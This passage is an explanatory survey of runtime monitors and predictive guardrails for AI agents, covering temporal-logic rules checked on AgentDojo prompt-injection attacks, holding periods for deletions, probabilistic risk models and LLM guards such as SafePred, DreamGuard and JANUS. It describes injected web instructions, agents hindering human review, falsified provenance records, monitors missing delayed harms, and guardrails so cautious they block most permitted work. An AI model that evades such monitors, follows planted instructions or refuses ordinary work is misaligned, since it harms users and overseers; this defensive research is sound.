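A flag can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. These results come from replays, which don't show what an agent would have done after a block. AgentDojo also counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the planted task, which happens during the run, so the detection rates don't measure how well such rules would prevent harms that occur after the session.

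### Why the rules could only recognise risky actions

AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user at the start, and the agent then works alone. The user has no opportunity to approve a proposed action, and none of the 68 tools serves that purpose. So *approved* is false at every step, and the rule

G (risky → P approved)

reduces to

G ¬risky.

The logic then adds nothing, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. STAC includes further messages from users, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

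Approvals need not be hard to record. In τ-bench, the agent must ask the user before it changes anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs contain clear permission before the change. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it could not show how many attacks the rules would catch.

None of the three attack collections records clock times either. Without them, a monitor can check that an approval came before an action but not that it came within the past 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules. In one log, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the owner's consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after it. This shows that the language can express the rule, but not how often the rule would catch a violation in practice.

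The rules became more precise where the recorded runs contained useful history. A rule that flagged every bank transfer caught 79.2% of successful banking attacks but also flagged 44.0% of benign runs. When Kekatos and colleagues exempted transfers to payees who already appeared in the account data, the figures fell to 70.0% and 24.0%. A similar rule for the maintenance agent might allow it to delete only folders it had created during the same session. The agent could then delete its own temporary files, but the partner's folder would still be protected.

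A rule about known payees depends on provenance, the record of where data or an action came from. Kekatos and colleagues show that an attacker can falsify that record, so a company that uses such rules also has to protect its records.

Labels assigned in good faith can still be wrong. An early version of the study's keyword list counted any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Two tools for adding and removing users had "slack" in their names, so calling either one prevented every later rule in that run from flagging anything. Correcting the error raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%.

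### Twelve fields for a better trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future tests record twelve fields for every event. The field names in this table are theirs, and the entries are for the invented deletion:

| Field | Entry for the deletion | Possible use in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | Day 1, 14:05 | Check that an approval is recent |
| actor | Maintenance agent | Set stricter limits for agents than for staff |
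| tool | File manager | Identify the system that acted |
| action | Delete | Recognise a risky type of action |
| object | The shared folder | Match an approval to this folder |
| recipient | None | Check where money or data goes |
| source | Disk scan | Check where the agent got the folder's name |
| approval_id | None | Find the approval, if there is one |
| session_id | Maintenance session, day 1 | Separate this run from others |
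| state_before | List of files in the folder | Establish what the deletion removed |
| state_after | Folder absent, 40 GB freed | Confirm what changed |
| trust_domain | Company storage | Separate trusted data from outside data |

The *object* and *approval_id* fields would let the approval rule require a separate approval for each folder. The *state_before* field would provide the listing needed to tell run A, where the agent deleted the partner's file, from run D, where the file was already gone.

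An extra field doesn't help if nobody can fill it in. Kekatos and colleagues point out that *approval_id* stays empty wherever the user never gets a chance to approve anything. Even a complete record of the deletion wouldn't reveal the partner's payment job.

Kekatos and colleagues also found that none of the three attack collections records whether an action is reversible, and their schema has no field for it either. For a deletion, an entry such as "restorable until day 46" may matter more than most of the schema's twelve fields.

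### Deletions that stay reversible

Each rule so far either blocks the deletion or lets it happen permanently. The company could instead let the agent remove the folder from view while the storage system keeps its contents for a fixed holding period. The permanent removal, or *purge*, happens only when that period ends.

Whether this helps depends on the length of the holding period. With a 14-day period, the system purges the folder on day 15, so the file can't be restored when the payment job fails on day 20. With a 30-day period, the system purges the folder on day 31, which leaves the company eleven days to restore the file after the failure. But 30 days is too short if the job last ran just before the deletion in a 31-day month, because it next runs on day 32, one day after the purge.

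The holding period *R* therefore has to satisfy

*R* > *C* + *d*,

where *C* is the longest time between two uses of the folder, and *d* is the time it takes to notice the failure, trace it to the folder and ask for the file back. For a monthly job *C* is 31 days, so a 45-day period leaves two weeks for the rest.

The company can express this as a proxy rule about the purge:

G (purge → P≥45 delete).

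Under this rule, the system may purge a folder only if the agent deleted it at least 45 days earlier. A working version would apply to each folder separately and would cancel the purge if somebody asked for the folder back. The company can see all the events in this rule, but the agent's session will have closed long before day 46, so the storage system has to enforce the rule.

The holding period does not satisfy G ¬h. The payment job still fails on day 20 and the payments are late, but the company can restore the file that day and the partner can rerun the job. Without the holding period, the partner would have to recreate the file, if it could. Ferrando likewise treats compensation, an action that makes up for an earlier one, as a different guarantee from prevention.

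The failure on day 20 also alerts people to the problem. If the system left the folder readable during the holding period, the job would keep working until the purge. The system therefore has to block access to the folder during that period while keeping it recoverable.

The company asked for disk space, but holding the data keeps 40 GB occupied for another 45 days unless the system moves it to cheaper storage. The agent must not have permission to purge, or it could free the space by emptying the holding area. The company might also limit the agent to one shared folder per session, so that a mistake affects fewer people while the company waits to hear from them.

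This approach is attractive because it requires the company to know little. Instead of the list of everyone who reads the folder that a sound rule against harmful deletions requires, a holding period needs only an upper limit on how long a reader might stay away and some way for that reader to complain. The limit can still be wrong. A 45-day period would be too short for a yearly audit that needs the folder, but a period of more than a year would make the maintenance agent nearly useless for freeing disk space.

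Some actions are also hard to reverse when they are half done. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to undo the earlier steps or call a person. If a monitor stops the maintenance agent after it has moved half of a folder, the partner's job may find only some of its files, which could be worse than finding none.

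A company can usefully hold an email only before sending it, because it can't make an outside recipient forget a slide deck. The delay also works less well than it does for a deletion. Hiding a folder before deleting it causes a failure that somebody may report, but a message waiting in an outbox harms nobody yet, so no complaint will alert the company to the outside address on the mailing list. Someone has to check the list before the delay runs out.

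## Estimating hidden states and future harm from a model of the world

A holding period treats every deleted folder alike. If the company could estimate the probability that somebody outside reads a particular folder, it could delete the folders with a low probability at once and ask around about the others. A monitor still can't distinguish the harmful run w from the harmless run w′, but it can output a probability of harm. These probabilities can be right on average over many folders even though they don't establish whether any particular deletion was harmful.

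### From a trace to a probability

A hidden Markov model describes a system that changes at random and that an observer sees only indirectly. It specifies the possible states, the probability of starting in each, the probability Pr(s′ | s) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and the probability Pr(z | s) of making observation z in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. In the simplest model of the invented case, a folder either is or isn't in use by an outside job, and the company sees only the folder's access log.

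Forward filtering keeps a running estimate of the hidden state. This estimate, called a belief, is a probability b(s) for every state s. When a new observation z arrives, the filter works out where the system may have moved, then gives more weight to the states that make z likely:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · Pr(s′ | s).

The sign ∝ means that the filter then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1.

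To get from the present state to future harm, a monitor also needs a risk function. Let rₖ(s) be the probability that a system now in state s will violate the specification within the next k steps. The number k is the horizon. For systems that change only by chance, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the risk of a trace by averaging this function over the belief:

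risk = Σₛ b(s) · rₖ(s).

A predictive monitor computes this figure before the agent acts and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. The horizon must extend well beyond the session. Suppose the agent deletes a folder that a monthly job reads, and the job is equally likely to run on any of the next 31 days. The risk is zero by the end of the session, 10/31 within ten days, and 1 within 31 days.

### One folder and two hundred

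Suppose that outside jobs read 5% of the company's old folders. The company's log doesn't record every kind of access, so a folder can be in use and still show no access in 90 days. This "silent log" occurs for 20% of the folders in use and 90% of the rest. The maintenance agent finds a folder with a silent log. The chance that it is in use is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%.

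With a horizon of 31 days, this is also the risk of harm from deleting it.

A 1.2% risk that may seem acceptable for one folder adds up when a maintenance agent deletes many. If the agent deletes 200 such folders, and whether one is in use has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 0.0116)²⁰⁰, or about 90%. Checking the log still helps, because if the agent deletes only folders whose logs show no use, 200 deletions would include about two folders in use on average, compared with ten if it doesn't check.

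The 20% is the shakiest number here, because the company can measure it only on folders that it already knows to be in use. If the true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 60%, the results change as follows:

| Folders in use that have a silent log | Chance that this folder is in use | Average harms in 200 deletions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.2 | 69% |
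| 20% | 1.2% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 99.9% |

At the $50,000 of damage assumed earlier, one deletion costs an average of about $290 in the first row, $580 in the second and $1,700 in the third. If a deletion is worth $1,000 to the company, the agent should go ahead in the first two cases and stop in the third.

The company can keep filtering after the deletion, using the absence of complaints as its observation. If the partner would complain on the day its job fails, then by day 19 the company has had 18 days without a complaint, which leaves 13 of the 31 possible days for the job to run. The chance that the folder was in use has fallen from 1.2% to 0.5%, and this estimate is at its lowest on the day before the payments fail. The filtering is still correct, since nearly all folders with such a record are unused, but this one is an exception.

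### When some steps are choices

Filtering requires a probability for every step, but for some steps the probability is unknown. For example, the partner's engineers may point their payment job at a different folder, and the company has no statistics on how they decide. Junges and colleagues use a similar example, in which an aircraft about to land tracks a maintenance vehicle near the runway. The error rates of the aircraft's sensor are known, but there may be too little data to estimate probabilities for where the vehicle will go.

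A Markov decision process can represent both kinds of uncertainty. Each state has one or more options, and each option leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A *scheduler* is any rule for picking the options. Junges and colleagues define the risk of a trace as the highest risk under any scheduler, so they assume that every unresolved choice goes the worst way the observations allow.

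Filtering becomes impractical in such a model because each scheduler produces its own belief, and the monitor must track them all. Suppose the folder belongs to one of n partners, each equally likely, and each partner has either kept its job where it was or moved it. There are then 2ⁿ possible beliefs, more than a billion for 30 partners. Junges and colleagues prove that a model with only 2n + 1 states can produce this many, even after the monitor discards every belief that is a mixture of others. Dropping further beliefs is unsafe because one that looks harmless now may imply the highest risk after the next observation. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also make the estimate wrong by any amount.

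Their alternative avoids listing the beliefs. It makes one copy of the model for each step of the trace, so a state in the third copy means "in this state at step three". The risks are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the system moves from each state s in the last copy to a "harm" state with probability equal to the scaled r(s). Any run that doesn't match the observations returns to the start, which has the same effect as discarding it. The highest probability of reaching "harm" in this enlarged model equals the risk of the trace, up to the scaling, and a standard optimisation method finds it in polynomial time. Computer scientists call this a conditional reachability problem because the goal is to find the probability of reaching a state given what the monitor has observed.

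Junges and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated aircraft and robots, allowing one second to process each new observation. In an airport model with about 20,000 states and a more complicated sensor, filtering exceeded this limit on all 50 traces, while the new method stayed within it on all 50 at a length of 100 observations. With a simpler sensor, both methods stayed within the limit on all 50 traces, and filtering was faster. The exponential growth is a worst case, and some systems stay far below it.

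Assuming the worst is reasonable for a vehicle, which can move only a limited distance in a second, but a partner firm has fewer limits. If the model lets any partner start using any folder at any moment, then under the worst scheduler, a partner always starts using the folder just before it is deleted. The estimated risk is then 100% for every folder, and the monitor in effect bans deletion. To get a useful estimate, the company has to limit what the model allows partners to do.

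### The highest risk in a range of models

One way to restrict these choices is to put a range on each probability. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use interval hidden Markov models, in which each probability of moving between states has a lower and an upper bound. An interval model stands for every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the bounds. The monitor reports the highest risk under any of these models. In the folder example, if a range of 10% to 60% replaced the 20%, it would report a risk of 3.4%.

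If the true model is in the set, the reported risk is at least as high as the risk that a monitor using the true model would report. Even that monitor has access only to the trace, so it would still report a risk of 1.2% for the folder.

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from sampled runs. They start with very wide intervals and narrow them as data comes in, taking extra samples from the parts of the model where the highest and lowest risks for a trace are still far apart. They prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities if the learner has the right set of states.

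In one test, with two robots moving on a grid, a monitor that used single learned probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval monitor overestimated it on nearly all of them. The difference matters most for rare states. An ordinary model estimates their probabilities from a few samples and can be far off, whereas the interval model keeps a wide range of possible probabilities for them, which produces a high risk estimate.

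During training in these experiments, the learner had access to the complete state of the simulated system, including everything later hidden from the monitor. The company lacks this information and would need it for a sample of its folders. It would have to ask every partner, or wait for complaints, to find out whether anyone had used those folders.

### Learning from an agent's past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as Pro2Guard, applies probabilistic prediction to language-model agents. It describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It counts how often one combination of these values follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into transition probabilities. During a new run, it computes the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes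 when that chance drops below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, 40.6% of outcomes were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.1% and task completion fell to 47.7%. The strictest version, which stopped the agent outright, reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6% but also reduced task completion to 10.4%.

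They also tested the system on a driving simulator without a language model. At a setting that caused no false alarms on safe runs, it warned of one traffic violation 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at a setting that also flagged every safe run.

ProbGuard's guarantee concerns the error in the estimated probability. If p is the true chance of staying safe and p̂ the estimate, then with enough recorded runs

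Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. Wang and colleagues used 30, and they say they were testing the system's usefulness, not trying to certify the models. A margin of 0.1 would also be far too wide for the folder, where the whole risk is about 0.012.

The guarantee also assumes that the yes-or-no statements capture everything that affects what happens next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed effect can break this assumption and that their bound doesn't cover the resulting error. For example, none of the maintenance agent's recorded sessions contains a late payment, so a model learned from sessions alone would give late payments a probability of zero. Before training, the company would have to add to each old session whatever it has since learned about that session's consequences.

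### Error bounds from past predictions

Once the company has such a record, it can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds the error of any predictor without assuming much about how the predictor works. Suppose a program predicts how many payments each deletion will delay, and the company knows the true number for 99 past deletions that the program did not learn from. For each of these deletions, the company subtracts the prediction from the true number. It then adds the 95th smallest of the 99 differences to the program's next prediction. There is at least a 95% probability that the true number will be no higher than this sum.

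When a rule is written in temporal logic, the program usually predicts the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. A negative margin means a violation. If the predicted margin is still positive after subtracting the error bound, the monitor reports that the run will comply.

The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if, for example, a new partner has started using the company's folders. The 95% is also an average over all deletions, so it offers little protection against rare harms. A program that always predicts zero late payments is right for about 98.8% of folders with silent logs. Its 95% bound will usually be zero too, which satisfies the guarantee even though the program never identifies a harmful deletion.

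If we demand 99.5% instead, we need at least 199 past cases, and with exactly 199 the bound is the largest error among them. If one of those deletions delayed a thousand payments and the program had predicted none, the bound for every later deletion is at least a thousand.

Conformal monitors can also do badly for more ordinary reasons. The one that Skurka and colleagues compared with the interval models was much less accurate. They attribute this to its assumption that the system itself behaves deterministically.

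### Rules about the states of a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a world model part of the safety rule. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

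They point out that a verifier needs a world model to check how a system's inputs relate to *outcomes*, and not only to its outputs. With such a model, a specification can mention things that nobody observes, so G ¬h becomes a usable rule. If the model contains the partner's payment job, the verifier can work out whether a deletion would make *h* true.

The result is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by level, starting with no world model at level 0. Above that are black-box simulators learned from data, then causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3) and models proven to agree with the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 also uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. In the folder example, this would mean an agent that cannot delete anything.

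Their definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should err on the side of overestimating those effects. They suggest representing human behaviour as a set of possibilities without probabilities, much like the unresolved choices in a Markov decision process.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model this well. They say the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of meeting it in reality over n steps. With an error rate of 0.1% a day, that is about 97% over 31 days. They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system would need accurate predictions to carry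 out dangerous plans reliably. That argument applies to a system that sets out to cause harm, but the maintenance agent delays a thousand payments without predicting anything about them.

### The most cautious plausible theory

When the data support several models, someone has to decide which one to trust. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees. Following whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but then even the member with the least plausible theory could block any action. As a compromise, they propose following the most pessimistic of the theories that the data still support.

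In the simpler of the two settings, the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. With enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm will not underestimate the true risk. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough.

The other setting allows the observations to depend on one another and to shift over time, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Here the method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. Let P(T*) be the prior probability of the true theory T*. If α < δ · P(T*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

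true risk ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory in the set.

The folder example can be reduced to two theories. One, with a prior probability of 5%, says that an outside job reads the folder, and the other says that nobody does. A 95% guarantee in case the first theory is true requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. After the access log shows no reads, the first theory still has a probability of 1.2%, so it stays in the set. It predicts certain harm within 31 days, so the bound is 100% and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The guardrail would block the deletion of every folder with such a log, although nobody uses 98.8% of them. Two more independent checks, each as informative as the access log, would lower the theory's probability to 0.06%, and the guardrail would then allow the deletion.

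Bengio and colleagues found the same overcaution in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with random rewards, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution first among their open problems.

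They also raise a difficulty with harms recorded elsewhere. One theory might predict when harm *occurs*, and another when somebody *records* it. If every harm is recorded, the two theories make the same predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If a harm ever goes unrecorded, the data favour the theory that predicts recording, which is the wrong one. The company's record consists of complaints from partners, so each late payment that a partner doesn't complain about counts as evidence for the theory that deletions are harmless.

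Later work has mostly added proposals rather than solutions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should learn a predictive model from its own interactions, along with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. That might catch errors in what the agent regularly deals with, but the maintenance agent never interacts with the payment job. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also come from sources such as its observations, its memory or the way a planner uses it. For example, a model of the company's storage might correctly predict the free space after every deletion without representing any of the partners.

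### When the model leaves somebody out

Every method in this section would fail if the agent's model of the world left out partners. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's prior probability by how well the theory fits the data, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero, however much data arrives. The interval monitor is cautious only if the true model lies within its intervals, and the true model lies outside them when the agent's model is missing a state. The agent would report a low risk with great confidence, and nobody would have a reason to ask the partner.

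Skurka and colleagues tested how much an incomplete model matters by withholding some of the system's variables from the learner in several environments. Their proof of convergence doesn't apply in that case. Even so, the interval monitor seriously underestimated the risk in only one environment, a version of snakes and ladders. This is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, because the learner could still see the outcome it was supposed to predict, such as a collision. If the company leaves its partners out of its model, it also leaves out the late payments it needs to predict.

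Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. The alternatives considered so far do depend on such assumptions. For instance, choosing the length of a holding period requires an assumption about how rarely people use a folder. When the assumptions are written down, somebody at the company can read the model and notice that the partners are missing, but this helps only if the reader knows enough to object.

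A better reply is that the model can include a state for "somebody we don't know about needs this folder" without naming the affected party. The company can estimate from earlier deletions how often that is true. The 5% in the example is an estimate of this kind, and a company that has never heard of the payment job could still arrive at it. Bengio and colleagues make a related proposal to look for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

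The estimate will be too low if the company never hears about many of the harms. If only half of the affected partners complain, an apparent 5% is really 10%, and the risk for a folder with a silent log rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. The company could test for this by hiding a random sample of old folders for a few months, keeping the contents safely stored, and asking all its partners whether anything had stopped working.

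An allowance for unknown users is also the same for every folder with the same evidence. The company can use it to decide how many folders to delete, how long to hold them and whether another check is worthwhile. It doesn't show whom to ask about a particular folder, because somebody or something would first have to think of a payment job.

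## Language models that predict consequences before an agent acts

A language model might identify the risk to the payment job even if nobody at the company has. Its training text probably describes many scheduled jobs that failed after somebody cleared out a shared drive, so it can predict that deleting an old folder might break a program that still needs it. Several research groups now use language models as world models in this way. The model predicts an action's consequences before the agent acts, and a guard blocks or corrects the action if the predicted outcome breaks a rule.

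Such a guard still can't distinguish w from w′, by the proof about matching traces. But general knowledge can improve its estimate of how often such deletions go wrong, and may help it suggest something useful, such as asking the partner first.

### From a proposed action to a warning

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen. Before each action, SafePred gives a language model six inputs:

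- a text description of the current screen
- the action that the agent proposes
- the user's task
- a list of safety policies
- the agent's most recent steps, up to seven in the experiments
- the agent's current plan

A language model prepares the policies by extracting rules from safety documents and merging duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

The language model then writes two predictions in plain language. The short-term prediction covers what will change on the screen, and the long-term prediction covers whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle that is hard to undo, or leads away from the user's goal. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when the screen can change unexpectedly.

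Next, the model compares its predictions with the policies and lists any that the action would violate. SafePred turns this list into a risk score. The action goes ahead if its score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harm and a suggested alternative. It then revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. This repeats until an action passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

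Chen and colleagues' main example of a long-term risk is the agent that changed the Python version for a whole machine. A short-term prediction would be that the new version is in place and the project runs, while a long-term prediction would also include the later damage to other programs. If a policy forbids lasting damage to the system, the score should exceed the threshold, and the guidance could be to create a virtual environment, a separate Python setup for one project.

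In one recorded run, an agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt and gave the action a score of 0.8. After receiving the guidance, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to enter the real password.

SafePred's short-term prediction for the deleted folder would be that the folder disappears and 40 GB become free. Its prompt for the long-term prediction is mainly about how the action affects the task, which here is to free disk space, so the deletion looks like progress. The prompt also covers irreversible changes, with file deletion as an example. But that warning applies to every permanent deletion, so a guard that acted on it would in effect ban deletions and raise the same false alarms as such a rule.

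The company could add a policy against removing files that other organisations may need. The language model's output might then refer to scheduled jobs, and the guidance might include asking the partner. That would be an improvement, but it would be based on general caution about shared folders. The Python warning is easier to get right because it depends on a widely documented fact about computers. Public text is unlikely to show which folder the partner's payment job reads, because that detail is specific to one firm.

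### Three more compliant tasks and one more success

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent running on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks that can tempt or trick an agent into unsafe behaviour, the agent followed the policies in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and successfully completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, which plants hostile instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

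They also reported separate results for OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, where an action could make later problems harder to detect, create a hidden security weakness, hinder human review, or replace the real goal with a measure of it. Their appendix lists 44 of these, made up of 22 tasks in two versions each. Compliance rose from 93.2% (41 tasks) to 100% (all 44).

SafePred's published success rate on the same tasks appears to be wrong. The table gives 35.0% with SafePred and 22.7% without a guard, but 35.0% is impossible with 44 tasks, since 15 successes would be 34.1% and 16 would be 36.4%. Every other success rate in that column is a multiple of 1/44. SafePred's success rate over all the OS-Harm tasks is also 35.0%, so the overall figure was probably put in the wrong row.

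The other published figures are enough to calculate the missing one. They are consistent with a total of 100 tasks, 56 of them short-term. SafePred's agent completed 35 tasks overall, including 42.9% of the short-term ones, or 24 tasks. It therefore completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%. Without a guard, the agent completed 10 of them, so SafePred's apparent gain of twelve percentage points is actually one task.

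The three additional compliant tasks are some evidence that prediction helps. HarmonyGuard, which does not predict future states, left compliance on the long-term tasks at 93.2% and reduced successes to three. When Chen and colleagues removed only SafePred's long-term prediction, compliance also fell back to about 93%. However, with a general safety warning in its prompt and no prediction, the agent reached 100% compliance but completed just one of the 44 tasks, so much of that compliance may have come from getting little done.

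SafePred also made the agent slower and more expensive to run. It used about 248,000 tokens per task, compared with 133,000 without a guard, and took about three times as long. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and providers usually charge by the token.)

### A running score instead of a written forecast

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn the instruction, each observation and each proposed action into a list of 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after every step. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the summary after that action and calculates the risk from the prediction. The summary plays a similar role to the belief in filtering, but the network learns it from data, and its parts have no assigned meaning.

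DreamGuard calculates two risks. One is the chance that the proposed action is itself hazardous, and the other is the chance that the run is heading towards a hazard. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues give a step that comes n steps before the hazard a target value of

exp(−(n − 1) / 1.5), for n up to 3.

The target is therefore 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the step before that and 0.26 for the one before that. Earlier steps and all steps of runs without a hazard get 0. DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps so that weak signs can add up. It then combines the average with the immediate risk to decide whether to allow, hold or block the action. It sets the thresholds for this decision from scores on safe runs, using a form of conformal prediction.

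On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps early. It also interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. The network had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs and interrupted between 10% and 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred needed at least seven seconds on the same hardware.

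Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, with much worse results than its developers had reported. On SafetyDrift, it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones, so a warning from it was slightly more likely on a safe run. In another test, a live agent running on GPT-5.1 faced 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones:

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
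| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

This comparison suggests that SafePred's 99% compliance depends heavily on the setting. It is not entirely fair to SafePred, though, because a competitor ran the comparison and these benchmarks mostly consist of tool calls, whereas Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for screens and written policies.

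DreamGuard is fast, but it returns a verdict without an explanation. In a case like the deleted folder, the maintenance agent could learn that a deletion was risky but not that it should ask the partner. A person who received the held action would have to work out why it was held.

### Training the forecast and the judgement together

A guard's written forecast can correctly predict many routine steps and still leave out the one that matters for safety. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training one model, Vanguard, both to write the forecast and to judge it. Vanguard first summarises what the agent will probably do next, then uses that summary and the run so far to label the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". In the paper's tests, only an "unsafe" label stopped the agent.

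During training, Vanguard earns a reward for each summary:

reward = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness.

Similarity measures how well the summary matches what happened next in the training run. Usefulness is the average score of eight judgements that the model makes about the run with the help of the summary. Each score depends mostly on whether the label was correct. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The guarded agent completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when the reward combined similarity and usefulness, compared with 35% with similarity alone and 39% with usefulness alone.

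Vanguard reduced the average rate of harmful outcomes on four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. The agent still completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the same share as without a guard. The largest drop, from 84.2% to 7.5%, was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents plan long computer tasks safely. When Vanguard was given only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, the rate was 49.8%.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how much improving the forecasts could help. On three of the benchmarks, the average rate of harmful outcomes was 14.9% for a version trained without forecasting and 7.2% for the full system. Replacing Vanguard's forecast with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2%. So forecasting accounts for a large part of the improvement, but perfect knowledge of the rest of the run would have removed only about a quarter of the remaining harmful outcomes.

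The paper's opening example involves a delayed harm in a different task. An agent sets up a program for lighting 3D scenes, which depends on a particular version of a graphics driver. Later, it plans to install a newer driver to train a model, which would break the lighting program. A guard can predict this because the record it receives includes the earlier setup. The maintenance agent's record contains no such step because the partner set up its payment job elsewhere.

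Even a perfect forecast of the kind Vanguard learns to write would miss the late payments. Its prompt is to predict what the *agent* is most likely to do next, using only the instruction and the steps so far. For the maintenance agent, the correct prediction is that it will delete the folder and report 40 GB of free space. The payment job runs nineteen days later on another organisation's computer. TRAC's sampled continuations would also miss the late payments, although Vanguard is much better at recognising danger within the run.

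### Whether the predictions are what makes agents safer

A guard can improve an agent's safety score without predicting anything correctly, for example by blocking most of what the agent tries to do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, therefore tested separately how a guard uses predictions, how accurate they are and whether agents act on their content. They compared three levels of involvement:

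- With **no prediction**, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- With **optional prediction**, the agent can ask a world model about an action but is free to ignore the answer.
- With **enforced prediction**, a guard checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then has to propose something else, and the guard checks that too.

The agent and the world model normally ran on the same language model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores agents from 0 to 100 on whether they stay within their permitted tools, data and communication channels, and separately on how much of the task they complete.

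| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

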